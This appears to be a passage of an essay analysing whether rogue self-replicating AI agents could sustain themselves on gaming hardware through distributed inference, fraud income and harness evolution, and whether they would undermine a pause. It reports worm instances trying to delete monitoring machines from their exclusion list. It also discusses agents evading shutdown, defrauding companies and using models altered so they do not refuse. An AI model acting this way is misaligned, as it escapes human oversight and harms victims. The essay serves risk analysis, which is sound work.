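| 10 trillion | 208 | 6.2 seconds | 1 hour 44 minutes | 0.002% |

Volunteers have been running models this way since at least 2022, when the open-source project Petals launched. Its developers reported speeds of up to about six tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which needs only a few machines.

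A dozen or so copies could get past the limit of about 30 billion parameters on a gaming card by working together. They could run an open-weight model with 500 billion parameters, slowly, and save it for decisions where a better model is worth the wait. But they would then depend on one another, so an owner who turned off one machine could stop the whole group. The steady exchange of data between strangers' homes would also help investigators trace the other machines.

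A copy on a home computer could also get better answers by using somebody else's account with a model provider, and fall back on its local model if the provider cut it off.

### Could it train a better model?

Training is much harder than inference to spread over home connections. The standard method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so training a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 430 GB of memory, far more than any gaming card has. In the most common way of sharing the work, the machines also exchange updates as large as the model. At 16 bits per parameter, each update would be 54 GB and take six hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. Researchers can reduce this traffic a great deal by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used such methods in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, but its machines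 were datacenter servers with eight H100s each.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked, is easier to distribute. In 2025, Prime Intellect used contributors around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The contributors' machines generated attempts at math and programming problems and sent back the text, while a central cluster updated the weights. Most of the communication was sending out new weights, which suits home connections because most download much faster than they upload. A rogue population could run the practice on gaming cards but would still need somewhere to update the weights.

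Processing power would remain a problem even with a perfect network. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand RTX 4090s running at a third of their maximum speed would need about 14 months to do the same amount of computing. A model that required 100 times as much would take them more than a century.

A population on consumer machines could probably improve its harness and retrain small parts of an existing model, as hobbyists do on a single graphics card, but it could not train its own frontier model.

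### What many small copies can do

Even if the copies can't pool their machines into something much more capable, they can still divide up work or try the same thing many times. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

But copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time on one problem in 20 and never on the others. Its average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each problem would solve only the easy 5%, no matter how the copies divided the work. A large population would therefore be better at finding easy targets than at overcoming a difficult one. That helps in a search for neglected computers, because the population can skip the well-defended ones.

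Repeated attempts also help more when failures do little harm and success is easy to recognize. The Toronto worm met both conditions, so retries let it spread through most of its network despite a low success rate per attempt. It was clear whether each login had worked. But a copy that writes 100 business plans still has to pick the best one, and a model that can't write a good plan may not recognize one either.

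Fraud fits the conditions fairly well. An RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model could write up to 38,000 messages of 300 tokens a day, so a thousand copies could write 38 million. Getting email accounts that providers didn't block and finding a way to collect the money would be harder than writing the messages.

According to METR (2024), even fairly weak agents could earn a lot this way. Its example is business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates someone, such as a supplier, to get a company to send money. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $100 million would rent about 24,000 RTX 4090s for a year at the prices given earlier. METR concludes that there seem to be no decisive barriers to rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people.

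The calculation shows that crime brings in enough money to support a large population, but not that small models could get it. To reach 5%, they would have to compete with experienced criminals who can use better models, and banks would have a strong reason to look for whatever the small models' accounts had in common.

In some tasks, more copies make failure more likely. If each of 1,000 copies had a 0.1% chance per day of making a mistake that exposed the whole operation, the chance of exposure on any given day would be 63%. A population could reduce this risk by dividing into groups that knew nothing about each other, but then the groups couldn't coordinate or learn from one another's mistakes.

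#### Could the copies improve by evolving?

*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 LessWrong post about the Toronto worm, suggests that the copies could get better without training. The worm's harness stayed the same between generations. If each copy instead tried to improve the harness before passing it on, the versions that spread best would become more common, and the population would evolve.

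The post describes one sign that agents might alter their own software. The worm kept a list of addresses it was not supposed to attack, including machines the researchers used for monitoring, and some instances tried to remove addresses from the list. The researchers' safeguards prevented this. However, removing a restriction is much easier than improving a harness.

Undirected evolution would also be slow. If one copy in 1,000 had a change that gave it 10% more descendants per generation, its line would need about 73 generations to make up half the population. At two weeks per generation, that is almost three years. Agents that deliberately redesigned their harness could improve faster. One commenter on the post thinks the danger depends on how much harnesses can still be easily improved, and proposes measuring this by evolving harnesses inside a game, away from real networks. The Toronto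 worm's harness suggests there is quite a lot to gain, although skilled people designed it.

Segerie concedes that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He expects most of the improvement to come from the open-source community, which keeps finding ways to make models smaller and easier to run across several machines. This is a better argument for consumer hardware than the evolutionary one. A population could replace its model whenever someone published a better one of the same size, and so keep improving without doing any training. It would remain behind the frontier, and the new model might refuse to continue the old one's activities. A copy that could test several models, or use versions that other people had already modified not to refuse, could get around such refusals.

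### The skeptical case

A skeptical commenter on Segerie's 2024 essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argued that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive the police.

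The critic agreed that superintelligent agents could do all this, but thought the threat from models around human level was overrated. Millions of other models would be working at the same time, some of them possibly misaligned, and people would have given them sensitive jobs such as AI research. A misaligned model in one of those jobs would already have the access and computing power that a rogue agent would have to acquire.

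The gap in computing power is especially large for a population on consumer machines. In the earlier growth example, the population leveled off at about 30,000 copies. Even if every copy had an RTX 4090, the population would have about as much raw processing power as 5,000 H100s, and its machines would be linked by slow connections. A single large AI datacenter holds hundreds of thousands of cards.

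A 2026 forum post defending the skeptical view predicts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's computing power for AI inference and will not advance the frontier of model capabilities. It makes explicit exceptions for cases such as AI companies neglecting their own security or rules preventing them from using frontier models for defense. The 1% limit is also less reassuring than it may seem, because the world has millions of datacenter GPUs and 1% of them would be tens of thousands, which is plenty for a criminal enterprise.

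The critic also argued that ARA began mainly as a benchmark, because it is easy to measure and rises along with more dangerous abilities, and that people later mistook it for a threat in itself. The critic said that one of the people behind the measure regretted how others used it. The original paper only partly supports the critic. Kinniment and colleagues did propose measuring ARA to inform decisions about security and monitoring, but they also wrote that systems capable of it could have "wide-reaching and hard-to-anticipate consequences".

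Another participant defended ARA as a threshold, arguing that a model that can't support itself probably can't do the more dangerous things either, so ruling out ARA rules out most of the direct danger. The critic accepted this, but said it was true only because ARA is a low threshold. Breaking into well-defended systems takes expert skill that renting a server doesn't require. If so, a population could survive and still be far from able to do anything catastrophic.

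### Does it need to keep up?

A population that only has to survive doesn't need to keep up with AI companies. The forum participant who argued that rogue agents could obtain GPUs imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security practices. The participant compared them to insurgent groups, which governments have rarely eliminated completely, but explicitly did not claim that such agents could take over, or that "somewhat dumb" replicating agents were a threat to focus on. Each cell would need enough skill to design its own security, which would be hard for a model small enough to fit on a gaming card.

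A population could also do harm without keeping up. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* argues, in reply to skeptics, that a worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding detection, much as a virus only has to be good at infecting people. The Toronto worm had no goal beyond spreading, but someone could easily give a similar program a harmful one, such as deleting data or attacking hospitals. A commenter thought covert cryptocurrency mining would be the most natural choice.

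The damage such a population could do depends mostly on how well its victims are defended. A cybersecurity practitioner in a related discussion estimated that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks. The practitioner acknowledged a bias, since clients often call when an attack is already under way, but had tried to allow for it. If the estimate is roughly right, a weak model with a list of known security flaws could do serious damage.

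Another commenter gave an 80% chance that such worms will appear in the wild by the end of 2027, but expected them to be mainly a "major hassle" for their victims, with losses not much greater than those from conventional attacks. That seems a reasonable guess for copies on consumer machines. Ransomware has closed hospitals and halted fuel deliveries without threatening civilization, and its operators are more capable than any model that now fits on a gaming graphics card.

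The disagreement is partly about how people would respond. The critic assumed they would keep hunting rogue agents, but one reply put the chance of that at only about 60%. Its author knew of no law against autonomous AIs that otherwise obey the law, and pointed out that shutting them all down would take cooperation from dozens of countries. Voters might not care much if the agents seemed to be minding their own business.

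This suggests a trade-off between survival and influence. A quiet population might last for years because nobody has a strong reason to go after it, but it would do little. If it started stealing large amounts of money, banks, police and security companies would have a strong reason to pursue it. Criminal groups manage to steal on that scale and survive for a while, but they often depend on governments that leave them alone, and it isn't clear why a government would protect an AI it didn't control.

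### Would it make AI harder to slow down?

If governments decided to slow down AI development, rogue agents wouldn't comply. Segerie argued that they could keep developing during a pause, so the key question was how long they would need to become dangerous. Another participant guessed that having quite powerful AIs in the wild would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Governments can find and regulate the employees AI companies depend on, but a largely autonomous project doesn't need employees.

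The critic replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue agents too, and compared the situation to an arms race between the United States and China over a weapon far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea might also be working on the weapon, but it would fall further behind as the other two progressed. If they agreed to stop, they could put pressure on North Korea.

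This answer works better for agents in datacenters than for agents on home computers. A pause would probably work by restricting a few companies and the large datacenters they use. Those restrictions would also hinder a rogue agent that rented GPUs, but not one running on a home computer.

Such a population also couldn't do much to undermine the pause. At the rate calculated above, 10,000 gaming cards would take 14 months to repeat a training run finished in 2022, and a pause would presumably begin with far more advanced models. The population could still improve its harness and use any newly published open-weight models. If the pause also covered open-weight releases, the population's progress would slow considerably. If it didn't, the publishers would undermine the pause more than the rogue agents would.

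The political effect could be larger than the technical one. If people believed that rogue agents were getting better during a pause, companies could persuade them that stronger models were needed for defense, even if that was wrong. The 2026 post already makes a version of this argument, which is that rogue agents could take over the economy if companies could not deploy frontier models against them. A population confined to consumer hardware seems unlikely to do that, because defenders could keep using the models they had when the pause began, and those would be much stronger than anything on a gaming card.

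The same post suggests that rogue agents could also help by giving the public a warning before more capable systems arrived. One commenter doubted this, expecting people to get used to a low level of harm from rogue AI. The history of spam and ransomware gives this view some support.

### How developers now rank the risk

Leading developers have lowered the formal priority they give to autonomous replication while models have become better at it. Air and colleagues (May 2026) trace the change at two companies.

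Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The first version, from 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. It defined those signs as a 50% overall success rate on a list of test tasks. One reader objected at the time that, under this definition, a model would officially lack the ability whenever Anthropic's tests failed to bring it out. Version 2.0, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether.

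OpenAI made a similar change in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It moved autonomous replication from the tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to the research categories, which OpenAI studies but which can't hold up a release.

According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy groups of rogue agents. It has nevertheless shifted its emphasis from setting a specific threshold for this threat towards testing underlying abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy.

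These decisions are evidence that replication is no longer widely regarded as a good trigger for safeguards, but weaker evidence that rogue populations would be harmless. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR still regard self-replication as a key ability in loss-of-control scenarios. A developer could believe this and still prefer to base its safeguards on a model's ability to hack or do AI research, which is dangerous whether or not the model copies itself.

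The change also matters less for hosted models than for open-weight ones. If a company finds that its hosted model can replicate, it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing weights is irreversible, so any test of an open-weight model has to come before release. The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI don't bind the other companies that publish such models, including Alibaba, whose Qwen weights were used for every copy in the experiments by Air and colleagues.
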